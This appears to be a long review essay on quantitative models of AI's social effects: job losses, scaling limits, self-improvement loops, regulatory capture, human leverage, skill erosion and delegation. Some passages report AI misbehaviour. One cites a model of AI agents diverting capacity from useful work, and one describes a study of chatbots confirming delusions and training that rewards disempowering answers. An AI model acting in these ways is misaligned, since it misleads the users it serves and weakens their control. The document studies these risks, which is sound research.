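*Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* (2025) uses system dynamics to study what happens to jobs and spending in Australia as companies use more AI capital per worker. The loop that could cause trouble is

jobs → (+) household income → (+) consumer spending → (+) jobs

*Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* explains how AI could push an economy towards recession. A small shift towards AI probably makes workers more productive, which lowers prices, raises real incomes and creates jobs. Beyond some threshold, displaced professionals compete for lower-skilled work, wages fall and households spend less, so even businesses that AI doesn't directly affect need fewer workers. People who keep their jobs may also spend less because they feel insecure.

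In the Australian simulation, even a moderate rise in AI capital per worker could double labour underutilization, which includes unemployed people and workers who want more hours. By mid-2050, disposable income per person falls by 26% (95% interval 20.6 to 31.8) and an index of consumption falls by 21% (13.6 to 28.3). To prevent the fall in income, new jobs would have to appear at least 10.8 times as fast. The results also suggest a threshold for AI capital per worker beyond which even rapid job creation cannot prevent consumption from falling. The exact threshold would differ between economies.

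Intervals like these cover uncertainty about a model's numbers, but not the possibility that it lacks an important loop. The reported results start from a rise in AI capital and follow its effects on households. They don't show whether companies would keep buying AI as their customers became poorer, or whether spending on data centres would replace the lost demand, as in the earlier example.

Australian data do not yet show such a process. DEWR, the country's employment department, found no signs of major AI-driven change in the labour market, and unemployment was 4.2% in February 2026. But a 26% fall spread evenly over 25 years is about 1.2% a year, so a few good years are weak evidence against a projection for 2050.

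### A map of the limits to scaling

*Limits to AI Growth* (2025) uses diagrams, without a simulation, to examine scaling, the practice of improving AI with larger models, more data and more computing power. Its main diagram has six reinforcing loops, in which better performance, competition and hype attract investment that pays for more scaling. One balancing loop represents the limits to scaling. The paper cites an estimate that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion-dollar budget would raise it to just over 91%.

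The paper names six barriers to growth but treats only three as actively restraining it: the limits to performance, data and energy. In its model, environmental damage and social harm do not feed back into the growth loops, because nobody holds companies to account for them. Leaving out these links sets their strength to zero. That may have been a fair approximation in early 2025, but it's a strong assumption for a longer period, since the paper describes residents opposing data centres and content moderators taking legal action. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 show that at least security failures now feed back into development.

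The map has been more accurate about capital. The paper says capital was not yet scarce, and Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025.

Further diagrams add the industry's responses to the barriers. For example, training on AI-generated data relieves a shortage of human writing but can lower the quality of the data available later. The last diagram adds one arrow to show growth damaging the resources it depends on. If the damage is large enough, the expected outcome changes from levelling off to overshoot and collapse.

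### Where does AI capability come from?

In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, AI's skill level is fixed. In other models, AI improves because people invest in it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), for instance, simulates investment, computing power, automation and economic growth together.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of what to include matters. It studies when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. Each link in its models has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The narrower models hold computing power and data fixed. In the widest model, better AI raises economic output, which pays for more of both. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the loops add up to more than one.

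This example uses invented numbers in the formulas of Cunningham and colleagues. In this example, a 1% rise in AI capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.6%, and a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5% and speeds up further discovery by 0.5%. In the widest model, a 1% rise in capability also raises output by 0.5%, a 1% rise in both data and computing power for training raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in computing power for research speeds up discovery by 0.4%.

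| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves algorithms | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 0.60 |
| Output pays for training and data | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Output pays for research computing | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 0.20 |

With computing power and data fixed, only the research loop operates. The total is 0.60, and progress slows if outside inputs stop growing. With all three loops, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates, even though the research loop is no stronger.

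Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, mainly for simplicity and because those loops are slower. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in AI capability on an Epoch AI index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. Including the economic loops would probably lower the threshold, so the conclusion that AI is still below it is more reliable for the next year than for the next decade.

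Investment can also restrain AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI agents divert some of their capacity from useful work. A loss that cuts capacity by 20% makes useful services scarcer, which gives agents more reason to provide them and lowers the probability of another loss from 4.88% to 2.97%. A model with fixed capacity would leave out this correction. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) starts with the diffusion of technologies, then adds investment and production. The complete model produces booms and busts when diffusion or investment is high.

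*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns that expected productivity gains can sustain investment before any arrive, and that firms may automate further to justify what they have spent. Delegation to AI could then rise even if the technology fell short of buyers' expectations.

### Who controls the rules?

Many policy models include regulation as an external input, although industries influence the rules they live under. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it. The risk is higher when technology changes fast, regulators know less than companies do and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which apply to AI.

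Suppose that an AI industry of size 100 would grow by 20% a year without rules, and that new rules cut its growth rate by 15 percentage points. In one version of the model, the effect of the rules stays constant. In the other, the industry gains influence as it grows, so the effect of the rules halves when the industry doubles in size.

| Year | Size if the rules hold | Size if the industry weakens them |
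|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 128 | 137 |
| 10 | 163 | 230 |
| 20 | 265 | 1,033 |

The second version also has a tipping point at 20 percentage points. If the rules stay fixed, starting at 19 or 21 points makes little difference, since the industry grows or shrinks by 1% a year. If influence depends on size, an industry facing rules that start at 19 points reaches 287 after 20 years. With rules that start at 21 points, it shrinks, loses influence, faces ever stricter rules and disappears in the seventeenth year. Hardly any government would let that happen, which suggests that the model still lacks a loop in which the public stops demanding rules once it no longer worries about the industry.

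Regulators also have incentives. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), a simulation of strategic choices, regulators tend to act less as the cost of regulating rises, and more as inaction puts their reputation at greater risk. The modeller varies this cost directly. To represent capture, a model could also let companies raise it, for example by suing regulators or withholding information.

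### One world or several, years or decades?

World3 treated the world as one unit, and a model of AI that does the same cannot represent countries with different rules. Suppose an industry of size 100 is split equally between two states. One has lasting rules that hold growth to 5% a year, and the other lets it grow by 20%. After 20 years the total is about 2,050, and the state with the rules has only 6% of it. A single-world model using the average growth rate, 12.5%, would give a total of about 1,055. The totals differ even though no company has moved abroad and neither government has reacted to the other.

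Those reactions could widen or close the gap. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that AI development often favours whoever is ahead, which would push states to relax their rules, but that several AI developers could also coexist. It also criticizes existing models of AI competition and regulation for neglecting the social context.

The period a model covers affects what it should include. In the table on rules, the two versions differ by only 7% after five years, so a modeller with a five-year question could treat regulation as an input set from outside the model. After 20 years, one result is almost four times the other. If experts take ten years to train, a modeller can take the number of senior experts as given for the next few years but has to explain it in a run to 2050. Small errors also build up over time. If the correct growth rate is 5%, using 7%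 makes the result about 10% too high after five years and 57% too high after 24.

### How the models compare

| Model | Explained from within | Taken as given or set by the user | Left out or not fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | A person's skill and delegation | The AI's skill | Wages, employers and politics |
| WillPetillo and colleagues | AI capability, harms, public concern, lobbying and regulation | Settings that users can adjust | Anything that has no bearing on limits to AI |
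| *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* | Underused labour, income and consumption | AI capital per worker and the rate of job creation | Effects on people's political influence |
| *Limits to AI Growth* | Scaling, performance, hype and investment | Scaling laws | Social harm, environmental damage and regulation |
| Cunningham and colleagues, widest version | Algorithms, AI capability, output, computing power and data | Human research labour | Regulation |
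| *GATE* | Investment, computing power, automation and growth | Policies that users choose | The politics behind those policies |

None of these models connects skill, income and political influence, although the argument by Kulveit and colleagues depends on losses in one area causing losses in another. Joining several models would supply these connections but would also have drawbacks.

A model with a wider boundary needs more assumptions and is harder to test. To add the economic loops, Cunningham and colleagues would have to estimate five more elasticities. Testing every combination of low, middle and high values takes 243 runs for five uncertain numbers and about 3.5 billion for 20. Modellers can test a random sample of the combinations instead, but they may miss the few that reverse the result.

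Models with wide boundaries are also hard to follow. WillPetillo and colleagues hid some of their model's logic in code and folders to keep the diagram readable, which makes it harder for others to trace a surprising result to its cause. Richardson argues that Forrester would have missed his main insight about cities if his model had included suburbs and national policy, because the city's own part in its decline would have been harder to see. RealKM's *The Process of Modeling* recommends starting with a narrow boundary and widening it as people point out what is missing.

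### Does the boundary fit the question?

*Closing the Loop* points out that a modeller without a specific problem cannot rationally decide what to include, because anything might be relevant. Once the modeller specifies an outcome and a time period to explain, readers can check the model against them.

- The model should explain anything that the policy under study would noticeably change within that period. The forecast of the city's population fails this check, because the jobs programme attracts new residents.
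- An outside input is acceptable if it would follow much the same path whatever happened in the model. The price of AI may qualify in a model of one office, but not in a model of the world economy.
- The modeller should have tried adding the omitted loop most likely to overturn the conclusion. For a model that predicts runaway delegation, that means a balancing loop, such as higher pay for scarce skills. For one that predicts a safe levelling off, it might be lobbying.
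- Somebody should be able to say which few assumptions produce the main result. If nobody can, the boundary is probably too wide for the available evidence, and a smaller model would be more informative.

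## Can human leverage and institutional competence be measured?

Few models connect skill and income to political influence, partly because influence is what modellers call a soft variable. They think it matters causally, but it has no accepted unit or data series. Trust and morale are other examples.

Forrester argued in 1961 that modellers should include soft variables, because leaving one out amounts to setting its effect to zero, which he called "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". The Systems Thinker's *Modeling “Soft” Variables* gives the example of tighter management controls, which lower morale and so eventually lower productivity, quality and profits. A model without morale would miss these effects.

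Critics reply that an invented scale conveys false precision. McLucas's *Incorporating Soft Variables Into System Dynamics Models* describes a training simulator for managers that calculated an organization's performance by multiplying its staff's qualifications by their motivation. Nobody had shown that qualifications and motivation combine this way, or what it would mean to double either of them. The managers could not see the formula, so they had no reason to doubt the lessons they drew from the simulator.

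Forrester's argument justifies including the variable, but not any particular value for it. A modeller who includes it therefore has to show where the value came from and how much the result depends on it.

### Five steps from a word to a number

1. **Define the quantity by what it does.** "Human leverage" is too vague to score. The degree to which outcomes change when people refuse, object or choose otherwise is something a researcher can look for.
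2. **Anchor 0 and 1 in observable states.** For a welfare office, 0 could mean that no objection ever changes a decision, and 1 that every justified objection reverses it within a month.
3. **Choose indicators.** Each should move when the quantity moves, and the modeller should write down what else could move it.
4. **Elicit the shape of the effect.** Experts say, separately, what would happen at several points on the scale. Half the leverage may have much less than half the effect if governments ignore weak protests.
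5. **Test the result over the plausible range.** If the conclusion changes within that range, the model has shown what to measure next and has not answered the question.

The model of a race between capacity and limits can illustrate the last step. Capacity grew at 20% of the unrestrained gap, and growth eventually stopped if limits grew at more than 20% of that gap. Suppose limits grow at 40% of the gap multiplied by human leverage. Growth then stops if leverage is above 0.5. If experts' estimates of leverage range from 0.6 to 0.8, they can disagree about the number and still agree that growth will stop. If the estimates range from 0.3 to 0.7, experts cannot use the model to determine whether it will.

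Pluchinotta, Zhou and Zimmermann (2024), in *Dealing with soft variables and data scarcity*, used a similar process to model how residents use natural spaces in Thamesmead, a district of London. Most of the important variables were soft, such as how safe people felt. The modellers asked a few academic experts to fill in forms with values, relationships and weights. They then ran sensitivity analyses to find the variables that mattered most, which shortened the list they had to discuss with local organizations. The whole process took about a year and made the guesses visible, but Pluchinotta and colleagues warn that participants' estimates can reflect their own biases or the range of values the modellers offer them.

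### Human leverage

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts "effective human agency" on a scale from 0, no meaningful agency, to 1, strong human influence "under the chosen assessment". The paper offers the scale only as shorthand, and the assessment would have to define its endpoints. The paper also makes two distinctions that a measure of leverage needs. A low score describes people's influence now, whereas permanent disempowerment also requires that they have no realistic way to regain it. A single score also does not show how influence is distributed. If half the population scores 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is the same as if everyone scored 0.5.

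National statistics report **labour's share of income**, but it measures what workers are paid, not how hard they are to replace. Suppose a company pays 60% of its income in wages and could replace all its staff with AI tomorrow at almost the same cost. Labour's share is high, but a strike would achieve little. At another company, a few technicians who earn 2% of its income may be able to shut it down. A better indicator would be how much output a company would lose if a group of workers stopped work for a month and the company could use any AI on the market to replace them.

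**The state's reliance on taxes from labour** matters if governments listen to the people who fund them. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison with oil-funded rentier states as Kulveit and colleagues. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has used oil money for public jobs and subsidies. This suggests that people can be fairly well off and still have little leverage, so living standards are a poor indicator of leverage.

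Political scientists also dispute whether oil weakens democracy at all. Michael Ross argued in 2001 that it does, after comparing many countries. But countries with bad governments may depend on oil because they fail to develop other industries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took control of profits that had previously gone to foreign companies.

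If Andersen and Ross are right, AI profits would make a government less dependent on its taxpayers only to the extent that the state captures them. Profits that stay with foreign companies would not have this effect. The indicator should therefore be the share of its spending that a government could still afford if its citizens stopped working or paying tax. Even a perfect figure would be of little use for assessing countries that are already democratic, since Norway had strong institutions before it found oil and has kept them.

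Strikes and votes are easy to count, but the counts are ambiguous measures of leverage. Strikes may become rare because workers are content, because they have given up, or because employers give way as soon as workers threaten one. Researchers could instead compare similar strikes at companies with more and less automation, and record how far output fell and what the workers won. For votes, they could compare places where a party narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost. If policy in the two groups became more alike over the years even though the parties still promised different things, votes would be losing their effect.

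The ability to reverse an AI decision comes closest to the definition of leverage, but the share of appeals that succeed can be a misleading measure of it. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 1,000 people a benefit. If 50 of them appeal and 40 win, the success rate is 80%, but only 4% of the wrong refusals have been corrected. To estimate the number of wrong refusals, auditors would have to recheck a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

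### Institutional competence

An organization's competence is its ability to perform, check and correct its own work. Measuring it requires tests with the AI switched off, because normal results combine what the staff can do with what the AI does for them.

A benefits agency could run a drill in which it turns off its AI for a week and counts the claims that staff process correctly. A single day would be too short, since people can work late or postpone the hard cases. The agency also has to choose a baseline. Suppose staff handled 1,000 claims a week before AI and the agency now handles 3,000. If they process 1,000 in the drill, they have lost no ability, but the agency can do only a third of its current work without AI. A model needs both the comparison with past output, which measures skill, and the comparison with today's workload, which measures dependence.

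The time to restore service after an AI outage is a useful measure of an agency's competence only if the record shows how service came back. If the supplier repairs the AI in two hours, the figure reflects the supplier's competence. The agency's own competence would show in how soon its staff resumed the work by other means.

An auditor can measure error detection by planting known mistakes in the AI's output and counting how many of them staff find. The sample has to be fairly large. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie between 39% and 78%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The auditor should also include errors that look plausible, because staff might catch every absurd answer and still miss the mistakes that matter.

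State-capacity indices cover many countries and years. The World Bank's index of government effectiveness, for example, combines surveys and expert ratings of public services and the civil service. But these indices measure how well a government works while its AI systems are running. If a ministry replaced its experts with a good AI system, the country's score could rise even as the ministry lost the ability to check or replace that system.

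### The rule for combining scores

The earlier example of citizens' votes, organizing and strikes showed that the rule for combining scores can change the total by a large factor. The rule can also determine whether growth stops. Suppose people score 0.9 for the effect of their votes and 0.1 for the effect of their strikes. The table uses their overall leverage in the model of capacity and limits, where capacity starts at 100 and limits again grow at 40% multiplied by leverage.

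| Rule | Leverage | Capacity after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.9 | 220 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 500 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.3 | 1,088 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 3,042 |

With identical evidence about votes and strikes, capacity levels off under the highest score, grows linearly under the mean, and grows exponentially under the other two rules.

The rule can also reverse a ranking. A country with two scores of 0.4 has less leverage than this one by the mean (0.4 against 0.5) but more by the geometric mean (0.4 against 0.3).

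The rule for combining the components into one score should depend on how they work. If people can get what they want by either voting or striking, it is reasonable to take the highest score. Noticing an AI's error and having the authority to correct it are both necessary, so the lowest score or a product fits better. McLucas uses a weighted sum whose weights add up to one, but he calls this a convenient device and asks whether influences really add up. If nobody knows how the components combine, a modeller can keep them separate or report the result under several rules.

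### A close look at *The enrichment paradox*

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han tried to fit a model of skill and delegation to real data. Its two equations resemble Huang and Vishnoi's:

change in *H* = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

change in *D* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

*H* is human capability, *D* is the share of tasks delegated and *K* is the AI's capability, all from 0 to 1. α, β and γ are the rates of learning, forgetting and reacting to the AI's advantage. The new parts are the constant 0.01, which lets someone with no skill start learning again, and δ, which makes people delegate more when others do. If *K* is below 1, both full skill and full dependence are stable.

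Park and colleagues calculate each forgetting rate from one published result, as β = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time.

| Skill | Decline | Time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

A formula with one unknown always fits one result exactly, so these fits cannot test the model, as the paper acknowledges. Several of the declines are also doubtful. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, not a 38% loss of ability. The navigation figure comes from a correlation, which does not give the size of a decline. The paper's factor of about 25 between the rates compares a rate per session with a rate per month. With both per month, the colonoscopy rate is about 43 times the flying rate.

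The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It uses the scores as a proxy for capability and internet access as a proxy for delegation. With three shared parameters, the first equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation is between countries. Suppose one country's score goes from 550 to 530 and another's from 400 to 410. A forecast of no change would account for over 90% of the variation in the later scores while missing both changes.

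The count of three parameters is also too low. Those three are the same for every country, so the model must also use a starting score for each country to give Indonesia and Sweden different scores in 2003. The paper counts such starting levels as parameters in a rival model but not in its own. Its measure of fit penalizes extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The model scores 521, against 541 and 547 for its rivals. Fifteen more parameters would add about 69 and reverse the ranking, unless estimating them also improved the fit a good deal.

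Internet access is a poor proxy for delegation, since a student with a phone still does mathematics in class. The fitted equation equates the two, so it predicts that Sweden's average score would eventually fall to about one point if 97% of Swedes stayed online.

Newer PISA results allow a rough check of the model. If its unit of time is a year, it predicts that a country that scores 472 and has 90% internet access will lose about four points in three years. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average scores fell by nine points in mathematics and about 14 in reading, and did not change in science. Chatbots might explain why mathematics scores fell faster than predicted, since 46% of students in OECD countries use them at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. But neither chatbots nor internet access alone would explain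 why science scores held steady.

The PISA test provides no evidence about the threshold because it treats delegation as an external input and so never uses the second equation, which closes the feedback loop.

The claimed threshold, an AI capability (*K*) of about 0.85, comes from a simulation of 100 people who start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks. Average skill ends at 0.59 if *K* is 0.85 and at 0.16 if *K* is 0.90. In the equations themselves, full skill stays stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the simulation's lower threshold to random shocks that push people across the basin boundary.

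A person's starting skill and delegation may matter more. With the paper's usual settings, *K* at 0.85 and no shocks, delegation can fall only while skill exceeds 0.85 plus the share delegated. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.8 and delegates 10% of tasks will delegate more than 15% after about six steps, and from then on no level of skill is high enough. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates 2% keeps their skill. The threshold of 0.85 therefore doesn't depend only on the AI. The simulation also depends on the share of tasks AI can perform, which appears in neither equation.

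To place real systems on this scale, the paper divides an AI's scores on four tests by human scores, caps each ratio at 1 and takes the mean. GPT-4 scores 0.86, just above the threshold. Its lowest ratio, for programming, is 0.67, so the lowest-score rule would put it well below the threshold. Newer models would probably score close to 1, where the scale can no longer be used to distinguish them. The second equation also subtracts *H* from *K*, but a school mathematics score and a bar exam result have no common unit.

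The claim that dependence is practically irreversible rests partly on an error. The paper gives about 2,000 units of time for recovering from no skill to half of full skill without AI, but its own equation gives about 92 units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Losing 99% of full skill under total delegation takes about 154 units. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, people stay dependent because the better AI is still available.

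The paper's policy results come from the same simulation. With *K* at 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI raises final skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full skill. The paper rightly presents the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model. To test it, researchers would have to measure people and AI on the same tasks and record how much of that work people hand over to AI.

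### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

Records of how people use AI avoid some of these stand-ins. For *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

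A transcript rarely shows a person's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. An AI model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation is rated "severe" for distorting reality if the AI confirms a user's delusion, and "severe" for distorting action if the user hands over decisions in many areas of life.

Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three kinds, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message the AI wrote and regretting it. The last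 two figures are probably too low because they include only people who revealed the harm in the same conversation.

The ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics cannot explain the whole increase. But the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed. For instance, if better models made fewer simple mistakes, users would complain about them less, and personal conversations would make up more of the sample.

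Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential. That suggests a reinforcing loop:

disempowering answers → (+) user approval → (+) reward for such answers in training → (+) disempowering answers

The study supports the first link, although users rated conversations lower when they later regretted what they had done. The evidence for the second link is weaker. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting answers with one of Anthropic's reward models did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

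These measures cover only part of what a model of gradual disempowerment needs. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see reality accurately or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by this definition. The study also does not measure whether people can influence what happens. A worker could understand her situation perfectly, object to it for reasons entirely her own, and be ignored. To measure leverage, researchers would need evidence from outside the conversation of whether her objection changed the decision.

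## What do simulations of individuals show that aggregate models miss?

A population with an average skill of 0.5 may consist of people who are all moderately skilled, or of a mix of experts and people who can do nothing alone. Most system dynamics models track only the average. They sort people into a few groups, treat everyone in a group as identical, and let everyone meet everyone else with equal probability. Sterman's adoption model, for example, shows how many firms have adopted a product but not which ones or whom they talk to.

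An agent-based model simulates each person or firm as a separate agent. Each agent can have its own skill, history and contacts, and chance affects which others it meets. The modeller writes rules for the agents, and their actions produce the overall pattern.

### The same epidemic simulated both ways

*Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2008) simulates the same epidemic with an aggregate model and an agent-based model. The aggregate model has four groups: people who can catch the disease, are incubating it, are ill, or have recovered or died. The agent-based model has 200 individuals, two of them infected at the start. Both models use the same average contact rates, infectiousness and length of illness, so any difference in their results must come from networks, differences between people, or chance.

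They tried five networks. In one, anyone can meet anyone. In the other four, people have ten links on average, which are random, concentrated on a few well-connected hubs, mostly local with a few long-distance ones (a "small world"), or limited to the five nearest neighbours on each side of a ring. They ran each network 1,000 times with identical people and 1,000 times with people who differed in how often they met others. The averages for identical people are as follows.

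| Model | Share ever infected | Day of the peak | Share ill at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 98% | 48 | 27% |
| Everyone connected | 97% | 50 | 29% |
| Random links | 92% | 53 | 27% |
| Hubs | 92% | 61 | 25% |
| Small world | 92% | 87 | 18% |
| Ring | 65% | 84 | 9% |

The aggregate model approximates the spread of a disease well when people mix widely, but poorly when their contacts are local. In a tight cluster, infected people keep meeting the same neighbours, many of whom are already infected, so the disease spreads slowly even if most of the population is still healthy.

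Differences between people also affect how far the disease spreads. Sociable people catch it early and spread it quickly, but they also recover early and leave behind people with fewer contacts. In the network with hubs, this reduced the share ever infected from 92% to 80%. In 2% to 7% of runs, depending on the network and the people, the disease reached less than a tenth of the population, usually because the first cases happened to recover before infecting many others. The aggregate model can't produce this result, because its epidemic always takes off if each early case causes more than one new case on average.

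Rahmandad and Sterman argue that many of these differences are small compared with the effects of chance. In the network with hubs and varied people, the average peak came on day 44, but policymakers would have to prepare for a peak anywhere from day 4 to day 75 to be 95% sure of being ready. In all ten conditions, the aggregate model's timing fell within the range that covered 95% of the runs. But this test is lenient. On the ring with identical people, the aggregate model passed it with 98% infected, although the runs averaged 65%.

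They also treated individual runs of the agent-based model as real epidemics and fitted the aggregate model to them. The fit was excellent on every network, but the estimates of how contagious the disease was were often wrong. The true number of new cases per early case was 4.1, but the typical estimate on the ring with varied people was 1.35. The aggregate model could reproduce the slow spread there only by making the disease less contagious. Similarly, a model of AI adoption might fit past totals well but attribute slow adoption to weak incentives when the real cause was closed professional circles.

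A model with the wrong explanation can also lead to the wrong policy. In the network with hubs, reducing contacts prevented infections in 75% of the population if people were alike but in only 59% if they differed. If the policy cost as much as infections in 65% of the population, it would be worthwhile only if people were alike.

### Lost skill against lost originality

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, study AI use at both levels. Each person in their model either works alone or uses AI, so adoption means the share of people who use AI, not the share of tasks they hand over. In the simplest version, the payoffs are

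payoff from working alone = b_h × the person's own skill

payoff from using AI = b_a − c × share of people who use AI.

Here b_h is the value of skilled work, b_a is the basic benefit of AI, and c is a crowding penalty, because work done with AI tends to look alike and loses value as more people produce it. Skill rises towards 1 while a person works alone and falls towards a minimum, η, while they use AI. Sometimes people compare themselves with someone chosen at random and tend to copy whoever earns more. They also occasionally switch at random, at a rate *m*.

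Suppose b_h = 1, b_a = 0.6, c = 0.25 and η = 0. If everyone had the average skill, the payoffs once skill had adjusted would be as follows.

| Share using AI | Working alone | Using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.35 |

Working alone has a higher payoff than using AI when few people use AI, but a lower one when nearly everyone does. The payoffs are equal when about 53% of people use AI, and that share separates the two end states if skill has adjusted.

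As adoption goes from none to complete, lost skill lowers the payoff from working alone by b_h(1 − η), and crowding lowers the payoff from AI by c. The balance between the two is

Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c.

If Γ is positive, the reinforcing loop through lost skill is stronger than the balancing loop through crowding. Here Γ is 0.75. If c were 1.2, Γ would be −0.2, and with an AI benefit of 1.1 the population would settle with half its members using AI.

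Random switching pulls adoption back towards one half. At a share *x* of AI users, its stabilizing effect is *m* × [1/*x*² + 1/(1 − *x*)²], which is smallest at one half, where it equals 8*m*. Two stable states are therefore possible, for some range of AI benefits, only if Γ is greater than 8*m*. This condition is easily met when *m* is 0.002, because Γ is 0.75 and 8*m* is only 0.016.

The averaged equations then show wide hysteresis. If the AI's benefit rises slowly, adoption stays low until the benefit reaches about 0.925, then jumps. If the benefit falls again, adoption stays high until the benefit drops to about 0.325.

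### When people stick to their choices

The averaged equations assign people who work alone the same skill as everyone else. But people who work alone are usually more skilled than average because they are practising, and someone deciding whether to copy such a colleague sees that colleague's results, not the population's average.

How much this matters depends on the ratio of the speed at which skill changes to the speed at which people switch between working alone and using AI. If the ratio is close to zero, people switch many times before their skill changes much, and the averaged equations work well. If the ratio is 1, people who work alone are more skilled than AI users by half the full range of skill.

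In the example, suppose the ratio is 1 and nearly everyone uses AI. The few who work alone have an average skill of 0.5, not zero, so they earn 0.5 while AI users earn 0.35. Others copy them, and high adoption is no longer stable at an AI benefit of 0.6. There are now two stable states only when the AI benefit is between about 0.79 and 0.96, rather than between 0.325 and 0.925. At a ratio above about 2.8, the second stable state disappears. Frigerio and colleagues found similar jumps in a simulation of 4,000 agents.

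Persistent behaviour therefore weakens lock-in, but it also divides people. The next table applies the paper's formulas to populations in which 40% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6.

| Timescale ratio | Average skill of people working alone | Average skill of AI users | Standard deviation of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

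If a skill halves after ten weeks without practice, people's current choices stop predicting their later ones after about three days at a ratio of 0.03, and after about ten months at a ratio of 3.

Despite its harms, polarization can help an institution keep its competence. Suppose that checking the AI's work takes a skill of at least 0.8. By the same formulas, about half the population qualifies at a ratio of 3, but fewer than 1% qualify at a ratio of 0.03.

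More varied AI output can also make adoption harder to reverse, because it reduces crowding and so makes AI more attractive when many people use it. With the ratio at 1, lowering c from 0.25 to 0.10 hardly changes the benefit at which adoption takes off (0.96 to 0.95), but it lowers the benefit at which people return to working alone from 0.79 to 0.65. Frigerio and colleagues do not conclude that AI output should be less diverse, since variety has value of its own.

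### Why returning is harder than adopting

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) starts with a simpler version of its model, without crowding or random switching, to examine when one person who behaves differently can persuade others to follow.

In a population of experts, everyone who works alone earns 1. A lone AI user attracts imitators only if AI pays more than 1, so this is the threshold of adoption. In a population that has long relied on AI, a person who goes back to working alone starts with no skill. They get better with practice but may give up at any time, and anyone who copies them also starts from almost nothing. Lambiotte shows that working alone spreads if the average skill of such people, over the time they persist, exceeds the payoff from AI. At a timescale ratio of 0.4, the threshold of return is 0.32. Between 0.32 and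 1, both full adoption and no adoption are stable. (Frigerio and colleagues' lower threshold of 0.325 is close by coincidence, since it comes mainly from the crowding cost.)

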